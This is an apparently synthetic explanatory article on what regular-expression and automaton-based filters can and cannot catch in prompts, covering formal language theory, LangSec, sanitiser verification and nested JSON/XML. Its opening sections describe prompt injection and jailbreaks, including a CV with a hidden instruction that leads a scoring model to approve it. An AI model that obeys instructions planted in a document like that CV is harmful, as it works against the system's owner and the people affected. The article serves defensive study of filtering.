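# Formal language limits on filtering adversarial prompts with pattern matchers

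## Pattern filters, prompts and formal languages

A pattern filter is a program that accepts or rejects text using fixed string rules, such as regular expressions or lists of banned words. Many developers who build products on large language models put one in front of the model to catch malicious prompts. Formal language theory, a branch of mathematics, classifies sets of strings by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them, and classical regular expressions can describe only the lowest class in its best-known ranking. The theory settles some questions about what a pattern filter can catch, but others need measurement or depend on what "malicious" means.

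### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model takes in one continuous text. The developer usually supplies the opening part, the system prompt, which sets the model's task and limits. The user adds a request, and the application may add documents, web pages or emails that it fetches. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that the model enforces no boundary between instructions and data inside this text. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before.

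Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary between instructions and data. The term dates from 2022 and means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it against the intentions of the system's owner or user. In David C's example, a recruiter's tool asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the CV, and the model may do so.

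This is an indirect injection, because the candidate has no access to the tool and only writes something that the tool will later read. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes direct from indirect injection by who attacks and through which channel. The attacker in a direct injection is the system's main user, who types the text in. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the text in a resource that the model will process, and the main user is often harmed.

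A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce what its policy forbids. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, since a jailbreak can work by overriding the system prompt, and NIST notes that indirect injections borrow jailbreak techniques. A filter can look for jailbreaks in what the user typed, but to catch indirect injections it has to read every document the application fetches, whatever the format.

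Practitioners take the threat seriously. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the risks of language model applications, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first for the third year running. It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare.

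### What a pattern filter does

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, treats a guardrail as a function that takes content and returns "allow" or "block". A guardrail can act before the prompt reaches the model, while the model is computing, or after it has responded. An input filter acts at the first of these points. If it blocks the prompt, the user gets a stock refusal and the model never processes the prompt.

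Suppose a shop wants to block messages about red or blue kettles. Its filter could use the single rule `(red|blue) kettle`, which blocks any message containing "red kettle" or "blue kettle". The filter blocks "I want a red kettle" but allows "I want a kettle in red", which asks for the same thing. It also blocks "Do you sell infrared kettles?", because "infrared kettles" contains the string "red kettle". The rule works as written, but it makes both mistakes because the strings it matches don't correspond exactly to the topic the shop wants to block.

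Working systems use rules of this kind, usually alongside other methods. *PLLuM* (2025), the paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a guard in which a fast keyword engine blocks slurs, patterns of personal data and known jailbreak strings. The guard also runs classifiers that the developers trained on labelled examples. When a classifier flags something, the guard can prompt the language model to revise its answer or refuse.

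Wang and colleagues write that rule-based guardrails use little computing power and make decisions that people can inspect, but miss attacks that depart from known patterns. David C objects to lists of known bad phrases because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. This objection is strong but imprecise, because a short regular expression can match infinitely many strings. An infinite number of attacks therefore does not by itself defeat a pattern filter. The filter's limits depend on which infinite sets a regular expression can describe.

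### Languages and the machines that recognise them

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, often written Σ. For a text filter it might be the set of all Unicode characters, and small examples use only the letters a and b. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and Σ* is the set of all strings over Σ. A language here is any subset of Σ*, with no requirement of grammar or meaning. For example, all strings of even length form a language, and so do all messages that contain "red kettle".

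A regular expression describes a language built from single symbols with three operations: putting one piece after another, choosing between pieces (written `|`), and repeating a piece zero or more times (written `*`). For example, `(a|b)*ab(a|b)*` describes the strings of a's and b's that contain "ab" somewhere. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, a non-technical introduction, give the everyday example of searching for all file names that end in ".wav". Many programming languages have since added features to their regular expressions that go beyond these operations, and the classical theorems do not cover those features.

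A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string once, left to right, with a fixed number of memory states. At each symbol it moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the symbol. An automaton for "contains ab" needs three states:

- the start state, for "nothing useful yet"
- a second state, for "the last symbol was a"
- an accepting state, for "ab has occurred", which the machine never leaves

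On the string bbaab, the machine stays in the start state for two b's, moves to the second state at the first a, stays there at the next a, and accepts at the final b. In 1956 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that finite automata and regular expressions describe exactly the same languages, which are called the regular languages.

A finite automaton has fixed memory, but it can still relate symbols that are far apart. As Fitch and Friederici point out, it can check that a string that starts with a also ends with a, however many b's come between, because it only has to store the first symbol. However, it cannot count without limit. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, consists of strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's. An automaton with a thousand states must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's, and from then on it processes the two strings identically,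 although they need different numbers of b's.

A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a memory that returns only the most recently added item. Fitch and Friederici compare it to a stack of cafeteria trays. To recognize aⁿbⁿ, the machine puts an item on the stack for each a and removes one for each b, and accepts if the stack empties exactly when the string ends. A Turing machine replaces the stack with a tape of unlimited length and can read and rewrite any part of it. Computer scientists use the Turing machine to define what any algorithm can compute.

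Noam Chomsky arranged these classes in what is now called the Chomsky hierarchy. Each level contains all the languages of the levels above it in the table, plus others.

| Level | Languages | Weakest sufficient machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 3 | Regular | Finite automaton | Strings that contain ab |
| Type 2 | Context-free | Pushdown automaton | aⁿbⁿ |
| Type 1 | Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton: a Turing machine whose tape is at most a fixed multiple of the input's length | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
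| Type 0 | Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | Texts of programs that eventually halt |

For some languages in the last row, a Turing machine can accept every string that belongs but cannot reject every string that doesn't. For example, it can recognise a program that halts by running it and accepting when it stops, but if the program never stops, the machine never gives an answer. A language is decidable when some algorithm gives a correct yes or no on every input. The language of halting programs is not decidable, whereas every language of Types 1 to 3 is. Because a filter has to give an answer every time, it can recognise only decidable languages, and a filter built from classical regular expressions can recognise only regular ones.

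### LangSec

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a research programme that judges security software by this hierarchy. According to its home page, programmers should treat all valid or expected inputs to a program as a formal language, and the code that handles input as a recogniser whose computing power matches that language. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began to formalise this approach in 2009. A founding article by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, appeared in December 2011. The LangSec workshop reached its twelfth edition in May 2026.

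In their 2011 article, Sassaman and colleagues describe an exploit as in effect a program that the attacker writes as crafted input and that runs on the target's own bugs and features. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on the code that decides which inputs to accept. They observe that most such code is handwritten, with regular expressions at best, and that regular expressions cannot validate formats in which structures nest without limit.

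The article's example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field. Developers tried to block dangerous inputs with regular expressions, but SQL is not a regular language. The article endorses defining a small safe subset of SQL for each application and generating a parser for that subset. It also calls for programs that exchange data to interpret it identically, because attackers can exploit parser differentials, cases where two programs derive different structures from the same input.

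SQL has a grammar, so a filter can reject malformed inputs, but a chat prompt has no grammar and any string is legitimate input. David C points out that parameterised queries enforce the boundary between SQL commands and data, and that language models have no equivalent. LangSec therefore applies most directly to the structured wrapping around a prompt, such as JSON or XML, and applies to the prose inside only with extra assumptions.

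### The filtering problem

Let B be the set of forbidden strings, a language over Σ. A filter is a function F that assigns "block" or "pass" to every string in Σ*. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, supply the vocabulary for judging it. Their definitions concern a model's outputs, but they carry over to inputs:

- F is sound if it blocks every string in B.
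- F is permissive if it passes every string outside B.
- F is exact if it is both, so that it blocks B and nothing else.

The first two properties are each trivial to achieve alone but difficult to achieve together. A filter that blocks everything is sound, and one that passes everything is permissive. A finite automaton with a single state can implement either filter.

Let B, the set of strings to block, be the language aⁿbⁿ with n at least 1. A filter that blocks every string of a's followed by b's is sound, but it also blocks the harmless aab. A filter that blocks only ab, aabb and aaabbb is permissive, but it misses aaaabbbb. Better regular expressions can reduce either kind of error but never eliminate both, because the strings that a classical pattern filter blocks always form a regular language, and B is not regular. In general, an exact pattern filter exists for a set of strings if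 and only if the set is regular. If the filter can be any algorithm, the set only has to be decidable, but some policies on the meaning of a text are undecidable.

### Existence, cost and error rates

Whether an exact filter exists depends only on B, but it is easy to read too much into the answer. Real systems cap prompt length, and under any cap B is finite, so an exact filter exists in principle, if only as an enormous look-up table. Amer and colleagues point out that when B is undecidable, a table exists for each cap, but no algorithm can produce the right table for every cap.

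A filter can exist even if no one can find it or run it with a practical amount of computation. Amer and colleagues cite a result by Ball and colleagues that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters need not exist even where exact ones do. Proving that a filter exists does not establish whether an efficient one does. For example, a regular language can require an automaton too large to build.

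A filter's error rate on actual traffic has to be measured, usually by precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks), recall (the share of attacks that the filter flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of benign inputs that it flags). The guard in *PLLuM* reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.92 on adversarial prompts, but those figures cover the whole guard, including its classifiers, and do not measure the regular expressions alone. Wang and colleagues record separately how many attacks pass the guardrail and how many then get a harmful answer, since the model may still refuse a prompt that the filter let through.

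Impossibility theorems like those above do not rule out a low average error, as Amer and colleagues show. For any probability distribution over strings, some finite set of strings carries more than 99 per cent of the probability. A filter that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted string less than 1 per cent of the time. The same argument works for any other tolerance above zero. It also works when B is undecidable, although in that case no single algorithm can build such filters for every finite set.

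Attackers, however, do not draw their prompts from the average distribution. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss. If a share α of uses is hostile, a hostile user gets a forbidden string past the filter with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. To take invented figures, if one use in a thousand is hostile, half of hostile uses succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, however well the filter does on everyone else.

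## What a finite-state filter can recognise exactly

Amer and colleagues show that pattern filters can enforce bans on phrases, a common kind of policy, without error. Let L be a regular language of banned phrases, and let B be the set of all strings that contain a member of L as a substring. Then B is also regular, because if r is a regular expression for L, then Σ\*rΣ\* is one for B. A finite automaton can therefore decide whether a string belongs to B in one step per character. In the simplest case L is a finite list, but it can also be infinite, for example when a rule allows any number of spaces between two words.

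### An automaton for one phrase

An automaton that checks text over the alphabet {a, b, c} for the single banned phrase abac needs five states, numbered 0 to 4 by how much of the phrase it has matched. More precisely, until the phrase occurs, the state number is the length of the longest ending of the text so far that is also a beginning of abac. State 4 is the accepting state, which here means "block".

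| State | Matched so far | Next character a | Next character b | Next character c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | ab | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | aba | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | abac has occurred | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On the string ababac, the automaton passes through states 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, and blocks the string. After matching aba, it reads a b as the fourth character instead of the c that would complete the phrase. It returns to state 2 rather than state 0 because the last two characters, ab, may begin a new copy of the phrase. A handwritten filter that started again from nothing here would miss the phrase.

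A phrase of m characters needs only m + 1 states, but the transition table also needs a column for every character, and Unicode has room for 1,114,112 of them. Kan (2025), in *Certified Symbolic Transducer with Applications in String Solving*, calls the result "transition explosion". Symbolic automata avoid it by labelling each transition with a condition, such as "any character from a to z". D'Antoni and Veanes (2017), in *The power of symbolic automata and transducers*, explain that characters can share a column if they satisfy exactly the same conditions. For abac, four columns cover all of Unicode: a, b, c and everything else.

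### Combining rules

Real filters have many rules, and some rules have exceptions. Regular languages are closed under union, intersection and complement, so combining them in these ways always produces another regular language. A combined automaton runs two automata side by side on the same text and treats each pair of their states as one state. It recognises the intersection if a pair accepts when both automata accept, or the union if a pair accepts when either does. Automata with n and m states give at most n × m pairs. An automaton for the complement is made by giving every state a transition for every character and then swapping the accepting and non-accepting states.

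Swapping accepting and non-accepting states reverses what an automaton accepts only if it is deterministic, meaning that each state has one possible next state for each character. A nondeterministic automaton can have several, and it accepts if any possible run ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton with n states has a deterministic equivalent, but that equivalent can have up to 2ⁿ states. A plain phrase list avoids this growth because it needs at most one state for each distinct prefix of its phrases.

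Closure also allows some use of context. Amer and colleagues give the example of strings in which one word occurs without a second word immediately after it. Shrink the words to single letters, and suppose the filter should block any a that has no b right after it. Three states suffice:

- State 0 is the start. An a leads to state 1, and any other character stays in state 0.
- State 1 means that the last character was an a. A b leads back to state 0, and anything else, including another a, leads to state 2.
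- State 2 means that a violation has occurred, and the automaton never leaves it.

States 1 and 2 both accept, because a string that ends in `a` also breaks the rule. The filter passes `abab` but blocks `aba` and `abac`.

Maintainers can also check a rule set automatically. D'Antoni and Veanes note that it is decidable whether an automaton accepts any string. The check removes the transitions that no character can trigger, then looks for a path from the start state to an accepting state. Maintainers can test whether a new rule adds anything by intersecting it with the complement of the existing rules. If the result is empty, the new rule is redundant. Otherwise, any accepting path gives a string that only the new rule catches.

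These checks can be slow in the worst case. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) cites a proof by Stockmeyer and Meyer that equivalence of classical regular expressions is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Stearns and Hunt found a polynomial-time method for unambiguous expressions, which match any string in at most one way.

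### Decoding before matching

Text often arrives in a form that the rules don't anticipate, with odd capitals or with HTML codes in place of characters, so many systems normalise or decode it before matching. A finite transducer, which is a finite automaton that also writes zero or more characters at each step, can do much of this normalising and decoding. Kan gives an example that swaps upper and lower case, turning "bigSMALL" into "BIGsmall".

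If a transducer decodes the text and an automaton then filters the result, a single automaton can do both jobs on the raw text. Each of its states pairs a state of the transducer with a state of the filter. When it reads a raw character, it moves the transducer one step and feeds the transducer's output to the filter. The language this combined automaton accepts is always regular, and Veanes, Hooimeijer and colleagues call it an inverse image in *Symbolic Finite State Transducers*.

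A transducer with one state can change capitals to lower case and delete hyphens. Combining it with the five-state automaton for abac gives a filter that also has five states. A capital A has the same effect as a, and a hyphen leaves the state unchanged, so the filter blocks a-bAC.

The same method works for any fixed number of layers, because two transducers in sequence are equivalent to one. If the decoders have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ states and the filter has m, the combined automaton needs at most n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ × m states.

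The number of decoding passes has to be fixed in advance to guarantee that a finite automaton can still recognise the result. For example, a decoder might delete every occurrence of ab in one pass. If a program repeats the pass until the text stops changing, the strings that vanish completely are the correctly nested brackets, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one, and no finite automaton recognises that set. If the program is limited to three passes, the set of vanishing strings is regular.

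Even one layer of encoding can require a very large transducer. Veanes and colleagues studied a decoder for numeric HTML codes, which write a character as a decimal number (`&#52;` is the digit 4). The decoder has to store all the digits until the code ends. They compared an ordinary transducer with one that stores the digits in registers, which are variables that transitions can read and change. For codes of up to six digits, the ordinary transducer needed over 10,000 times as many states and 135,000 times as many transitions.

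Registers save space but make analysis harder. According to D'Antoni and Veanes, most questions about transducers with registers are undecidable in general, including whether the transducer accepts any input.

Decoders for formats such as Base64, which represents arbitrary bytes with 64 printable characters, must combine several characters before they can output anything. *Static Analysis of String Encoders and Decoders* models them as transducers that read a bounded number of characters in one step. Over a finite alphabet such as Unicode, reading several characters at once only makes the description shorter, because an ordinary automaton can store a bounded group of characters in its state. Over infinite alphabets, it lets the transducers express more, and equivalence becomes undecidable.

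A machine that writes its output as it reads cannot perform some processing steps. *Certified Splitting* (Nidhögg, 2026) considers programs that cut text into tokens by always taking the longest match. Suppose the permitted tokens are a single a and any run of a's followed by a b. After a thousand a's, the program still can't determine where the first token ends, because a b may or may not follow, so no transducer that commits to its output in a single pass can mark the token boundaries. But an automaton can check proposed boundaries, so a nondeterministic automaton can guess them and check its guess. A filter that works on the tokens therefore stays finite-state.

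### Formal checks on web sanitisers

Researchers have already applied this theory to web security. A sanitiser is a function that escapes or removes dangerous characters in untrusted text before a web page displays it, so that attackers cannot smuggle in scripts. Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, present a small programming language, BEK, whose programs compile to transducers. Their tool can then check three properties for all inputs at once:

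- whether two sanitisers are equivalent
- whether applying a sanitiser twice has the same effect as applying it once (idempotence)
- whether two sanitisers give the same result in either order (commutativity)

Two escaping functions in a Google framework prevent certain attacks only when they run in one order.

The team compared seven implementations of HTMLEncode, a standard sanitiser. Four came from internal sources, and freelancers wrote the other three from an English description. Four of the seven were equivalent, and each of the remaining three differed from all the others. Only 12 of the 42 ordered pairs (28.6 per cent) commuted. None was idempotent, because each replaces `&` with `&amp;`, and a second pass escapes the ampersand in `&amp;`. In a separate set of 24 sanitisers, 19 were idempotent, and only two always allowed the input to be recovered from the output.

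The tool can also determine whether any input could make a sanitiser produce a given attack string. Hooimeijer and colleagues checked the seven implementations against strings from a public list of scripting attacks, with some additions. All seven ruled out every string aimed at ordinary HTML text, but six ruled out only 93.5 per cent of those aimed at HTML attributes.

They also examined 21 filters from Internet Explorer 8 and could express 17 in BEK. The other four keep a list of characters that can grow without limit, which a finite transducer cannot store. The team checked all 136 pairs of the 17 filters and found that the order of application made no difference. These proofs are much stronger than tests on sample inputs, but they apply to the BEK versions. People translated the code by hand, taking several hours per sanitiser, and a translation error could invalidate a result.

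A short example program in Veanes and colleagues contains the mistake described above for abac. It is supposed to extract every tag that consists of an opening angle bracket, one other character and a closing bracket. On the input `<a<a>` it outputs nothing, although `<a>` is there, because it returns to its start state at the second opening bracket. Their method produced an eight-state automaton for the inputs that contain such a tag but yield no output. The method can also turn that automaton into a regular expression, which gives the programmer a full description of these failures rather than one failing test.

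### The exact boundary

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, identifies exactly which languages finite automata can recognise. Given a language and two possible beginnings of a string, x and y, a continuation z distinguishes them if exactly one of xz and yz belongs to the language. If no continuation distinguishes x from y, they belong to the same group, and a filter can treat them identically from then on. The language is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise it, if and only if the number of groups is finite. That number is also the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for the language.

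For strings that contain abac there are five groups, so a deterministic automaton needs at least five states to recognise them. For example, the continuation c distinguishes aba from ab, because abac contains the phrase and abc does not.

In the language of strings w#w, the same word of a's and b's appears on both sides of the marker #. Appending #w to w gives a string in the language, but appending it to any other word does not. Each word is therefore in a group of its own, and since there are infinitely many words, the language is not regular.

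The theorem also shows how many states an automaton needs when a length limit makes the language finite. If w must have exactly 20 letters, there are 2²⁰ possible words, and the automaton needs over a million states just to distinguish them. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (Ganty, Köpf and Valero, 2016) makes the same kind of argument about length fields, the numbers in a message that state how long its body is. An automaton needs at least 10ⁿ states for a decimal field of n digits, while a context-free grammar for it grows only in proportion to n. The HTML decoder above grew so large for a similar reason, since different digits lead to different characters.

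A rule that compares two parts of a text is therefore much more likely to cause trouble than a long list of phrases.

### Regex engines that go further

Many programming languages have added backreferences to classical regular expressions. The backreference `\1` matches another copy of whatever text the first bracketed group matched. The pattern `^((a|b)*)#\1$`, in which `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text, accepts exactly the strings w#w. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) explains that the engine has to compare the input with captured text of any length, which no finite automaton can do. Backreferences can also describe languages that are not context-free. Ganty and colleagues show that no finite set of context-free grammars, all of which must accept the input, can express an equality test on words of unlimited length.

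Some engines also support recursion, which lets a pattern call itself. In Perl-compatible engines, `^(a(?1)?b)$` recognises aⁿbⁿ for n of at least 1. Lookahead, which checks what comes next without consuming it, does not add this power by itself. For example, the three-state automaton above implements `a(?!b)`, the pattern for "a without b after it".

The extra power can make matching slower. Matching with backreferences is NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Adding lookarounds (lookahead and lookbehind) makes it PSPACE-complete. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* concludes that matching one string against one modern pattern can encode whether two classical expressions are equivalent.

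These results treat the pattern as part of the input. For a fixed pattern, matching takes time polynomial in the length of the text, but the exponent can grow with the number of captured groups. An attacker who finds a slow case can tie up the filter with a single message, which is called regular expression denial of service. Many engines are vulnerable even without backreferences, because they try alternatives one after another even when an automaton could match in one pass. Google's RE2 leaves out backreferences and matches in time linear in the length of the text.

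Backreferences also limit how well developers can analyse their rules. An algorithm can always find the smallest deterministic automaton for a classical expression. Freydenberger proved that, for expressions with backreferences, no algorithm can always find the shortest equivalent or the one with the fewest variables. A team that needs to verify its filter therefore has good reason to use only classical patterns, even when the engine supports backreferences.

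### Listed phrasings and what they mean

The banned-phrase result guarantees exact recognition only of L, the phrasings that someone wrote down. L may omit some ways of making the forbidden request, and no analysis of the automaton can reveal which ones. The sanitiser checks have the same limit. One implementation of HTMLEncode provably never outputs any attack string in the test set, but the proof doesn't cover attack strings outside that set.

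There is a fixed test for browser attack strings, which is whether a browser runs the script, but there is none for requests in ordinary language, which people can paraphrase freely. If the kettle shop adds "kettle in red" to its banned phrases, the filter will still miss "a kettle the colour of a tomato".

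## Nested JSON and XML

Applications often pass text to a model inside JSON or XML, two formats in which pieces of data can be nested to any depth. JSON puts named fields in braces and lists in square brackets, so an order might be written as `{"item": "kettle", "notes": ["gift", "ring the bell"]}`. XML puts each piece between an opening and a closing tag of the same name, as in `<note>ring the bell</note>`.

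Nesting does not affect a plain ban on a phrase. An automaton for "red kettle" can ignore the braces and tags, and it finds the phrase as easily at depth 1,000 as at depth 1. JSON strings may contain character escapes, but these are a single layer of encoding, so the automaton can be built to match the escaped forms too.

Filtering becomes difficult when a rule depends on where the text appears. Suppose a kettle shop screens delivery notes but not reviews, and reviews can contain replies, which can contain further replies. The filter then has to track which JSON objects or XML elements are still open around the text it is reading.

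### Unlimited depth

A string of brackets is correctly nested if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket and no bracket stays open at the end. No finite automaton can check this at unlimited depth, even with one type of bracket.

The proof works as it did for w#w. If two prefixes consist of i and j opening brackets, with i ≠ j, then appending i closing brackets completes the first but not the second. Each such prefix is therefore in a different Myhill–Nerode class, so there are infinitely many classes.

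### The cost of a depth limit

A depth limit makes the language regular again, but the automaton can become very large. With one type of bracket, it only has to count the open brackets. JSON has two types, and their order matters. `{[` and `[{` have the same depth, but the first must close with `]}` and the second with `}]`. The automaton's states therefore have to encode the whole sequence of open brackets, which a pushdown automaton would keep on its stack.

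There are 2ᵏ possible stacks with exactly k open brackets. If the nesting limit is 10, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047. No two of these stacks can share a state, because the closing brackets that complete one do not complete the other. One state per stack is enough, plus one more for strings that have already broken a rule.

With t types of bracket and a depth limit of d, there are 1 + t + t² + … + tᵈ possible stacks. In XML, every tag name acts as its own type of bracket, so t can easily be 10 or more.

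| Types of bracket | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 63 | 2,047 | 2,097,151 |
| 10 | 111,111 | 11,111,111,111 | about 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

Most real documents are shallow. *Streaming Validation of JSON Documents Against Schemas* (Le Glaunec, Li and Mamouras, 2025) lists the depths of 15 large JSON datasets, including property listings, crime records and football statistics. Fourteen have a depth of at most 10, and the other, a compiler's description of a program's source code, has a depth of 280. An automaton for two bracket types at that depth would need an 85-digit number of states, while a stack could hold the same information in 280 bits, or 35 bytes.

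A limit of 10 would suit most of these datasets, but an attacker can choose a document's depth. A sound filter must block everything deeper than its limit, including harmless documents.

### Documents that are already well formed

The automaton above uses its states to check that brackets match. Sometimes another program has already checked this, or the application wrote the document and the attacker supplied only some text inside it. In *Validating Streaming XML Documents* (2002), Segoufin and Vianu asked what a finite automaton can check if it may assume that every tag closes correctly.

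A document type definition (DTD) gives one rule per tag, and the rule is a regular expression for the sequence of tags allowed directly inside it. For example, an `order` might contain any number of `item` tags, each of which contains either a `name` or a `code`. The rules ignore the text between tags. A DTD is recursive if some tag can appear inside another copy of itself, directly or through other tags, as with replies to replies.

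Every non-recursive type has a finite automaton that validates it, even without the assumption. The construction starts with an automaton for the tags allowed inside the root. It replaces each step that reads a child tag with an automaton for the whole child, including its closing tag, then does the same for the child's own children. The process ends because no tag leads back to itself. Segoufin and Vianu proved that no finite automaton can do this full check for a recursive type, for essentially the reason given above: it would reach the same state at two different depths and accept a document whose tags don't match.

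If the input is known to be well formed, a finite automaton can also validate some recursive types. Write a for an opening tag and ā for its closing tag. In one of Segoufin and Vianu's examples, the root r contains one a, and each a contains either another a or nothing. In their notation the rules are r → a and a → a?, where the question mark means "optional". Every valid document is a single chain:

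r aⁿ āⁿ r̄

The automaton only has to check that a run of opening tags is followed by a run of closing tags. It cannot check that the runs have equal length, but the assumption guarantees that.

Now change the first rule to r → aa, so that the root contains two chains side by side. A valid document has the form

r aᵐ āᵐ aⁿ āⁿ r̄

When the root contains two chains of nested a elements, an opening a follows a closing ā exactly once, after the first chain has closed completely. A finite automaton can check that this happens once, but it cannot check that it happens at the right depth. In the document r a a ā a ā ā r̄, which is also well formed, an opening a follows a closing ā exactly once, but the root has only one child, which has two children.

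More states do not help. Suppose an automaton has three states. If it reads the same tag over and over, its states soon repeat in a cycle of length 1, 2 or 3. Six is a multiple of all three lengths, so nine copies of a tag leave it in the same state as three copies. It therefore has to give the same answer on these two well-formed documents:

- r a⁹ ā⁹ a³ ā³ r̄, which is valid
- r a⁹ ā³ a³ ā⁹ r̄, which is invalid because the second chain starts inside the first

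For an automaton with p states, 3 becomes p and 9 becomes p + p!, where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p.

One fix is to change the format. If the two chains use different tags, a₁ and a₂, the automaton can check the regular expression r a₁\* ā₁\* a₂\* ā₂\* r̄. Segoufin and Vianu proved that every DTD has a refinement of this kind, whose tag names carry enough extra information for a finite automaton to do the check. The refinement's size is at most quadratic in the size of the original DTD.

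It is still unclear exactly which recursive types a finite automaton can validate on well-formed input. *Constant-memory validation of streaming XML documents against DTDs* (Segoufin and Sirangelo, 2007) calls types that can be validated this way streamable. The 2002 paper built an automaton that compares neighbouring tags, but also gave an example of a streamable type that this automaton gets wrong. Validating that type requires tracking whether certain pairs of tags have occurred an even or odd number of times.

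Segoufin and Sirangelo added such counting, along with more general operations from finite group theory, and conjectured that the result covers every streamable type. In *Stackless Processing of Streamed Trees* (2020), Barloy, Murlak and Paperman settled a special case but described the general problem as open. The general problem is one instance of asking whether a regular language can separate two sets of nested strings.

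### Closing tags with and without names

XML closing tags repeat the name of the element they close, so a finite automaton can tell what kind of element is ending without remembering which ones are open. For example, suppose a typesetting program alternates between single and double quotation marks for nested quotations, in a document whose only tags are `quote` and `bold`. An automaton with two states can track whether the number of open quotations is even or odd by switching state at every `<quote>` and `</quote>` and ignoring the bold tags.

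If every piece ends with the same bare bracket, as in `quote{bold{}}`, a closing bracket does not show whether a quotation or a stretch of bold text has ended, so the automaton cannot determine whether to change state. Barloy and colleagues use the same even-or-odd property, with abstract letters, to show what they call "the cost of succinctness". Segoufin and Sirangelo likewise note that finite automata can validate strictly fewer kinds of document when closing brackets are unnamed.

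JSON is closer to the bare form because its closing brackets distinguish objects from lists but do not repeat the key. An object under `"review"` and an object under `"note"` both end with `}`. A finite-state rule that works on XML may therefore fail on the same data in JSON. The theorems do not transfer directly to JSON, because the keys within an object normally differ and list elements have no keys. Barloy and colleagues say that an application to JSON would have to account for this.

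### Counting depth without a stack

Barloy and colleagues describe a machine that falls between a finite automaton and a pushdown automaton in power. It has one counter and a fixed number of registers. The counter goes up by one at each opening tag and down by one at each closing tag, so it always holds the current depth. The machine can save the current depth in a register and later test whether the depth is above, below or equal to the saved value, but it can do no other arithmetic.

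This is enough for many rules about location. To find every b that has an a somewhere above it, the machine saves the depth when it reads the outermost a. Every b it reads before the depth falls below that value is a match. The machine can ignore any a's nested inside the outermost one, so it needs only one register.

Finding every b *directly* inside an a is harder because it takes one bit of memory per level of nesting. The a's can form a long chain mixed with other tags, and each time an element closes, the machine must have a record of whether the element around it is an a.

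If closing brackets carry no names, a counting argument shows that registers cannot supply this memory. A machine with m states and k registers can be in at most m × (n + 1)ᵏ different conditions at depth n, but there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which levels are a's. With 10 states, two registers and depth 20, the machine has at most 4,410 conditions to distinguish 1,048,576 cases. Barloy and colleagues prove, by a longer argument, that the machine also fails when closing tags are named.

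The table gives their results for four rules, all on well-formed input. The answers are the same for named tags and bare brackets.

| Pieces to find | Finite automaton | Depth counter and registers | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every b at any depth inside a root a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every b directly inside a root a | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every b with an a anywhere above it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every b directly inside an a | No | No | Yes |

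A field in a JSON document usually gets its meaning from the object that directly contains it, so the last row is probably the most relevant to a filter. The counter also cannot replace the initial check that brackets match, because there are 2ⁿ possible stacks of braces and square brackets at depth n, and the same counting argument shows that the counter cannot distinguish them all.

### Stacks for JSON schemas

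A visibly pushdown automaton is a pushdown automaton in which the input symbol alone determines whether the stack grows, shrinks or stays the same. JSON fits this restriction well because `{` and `[` add an item to the stack, `}` and `]` remove one, and everything else leaves the stack unchanged.

Two visibly pushdown automata always have stacks of the same height when they read the same document, so a single automaton can run both side by side. As a result, developers can combine rules with "and", "or" and "not", as they can with finite automata. Context-free languages in general do not allow this, because the intersection of two of them is not always context-free.

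A JSON schema describes the JSON documents that an application accepts. It can require certain keys, fix the type of each value, combine other schemas, and refer to itself to allow unlimited nesting. Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet (2022), in *Validating Streaming JSON Documents with Learned VPAs*, proved that every JSON schema has a visibly pushdown automaton that accepts exactly the documents satisfying the schema.

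The proof first simplifies the documents by replacing every string value with one symbol and every number with another (with a separate symbol for integers), and by assuming a finite list of keys. The automaton can therefore confirm that a delivery note is a string in the right place, but it cannot distinguish "ring the bell" from a prompt injection. Real schemas can also require a string value to match a regular expression. Finite automata can check this, with the same strengths and limits as in the previous section.

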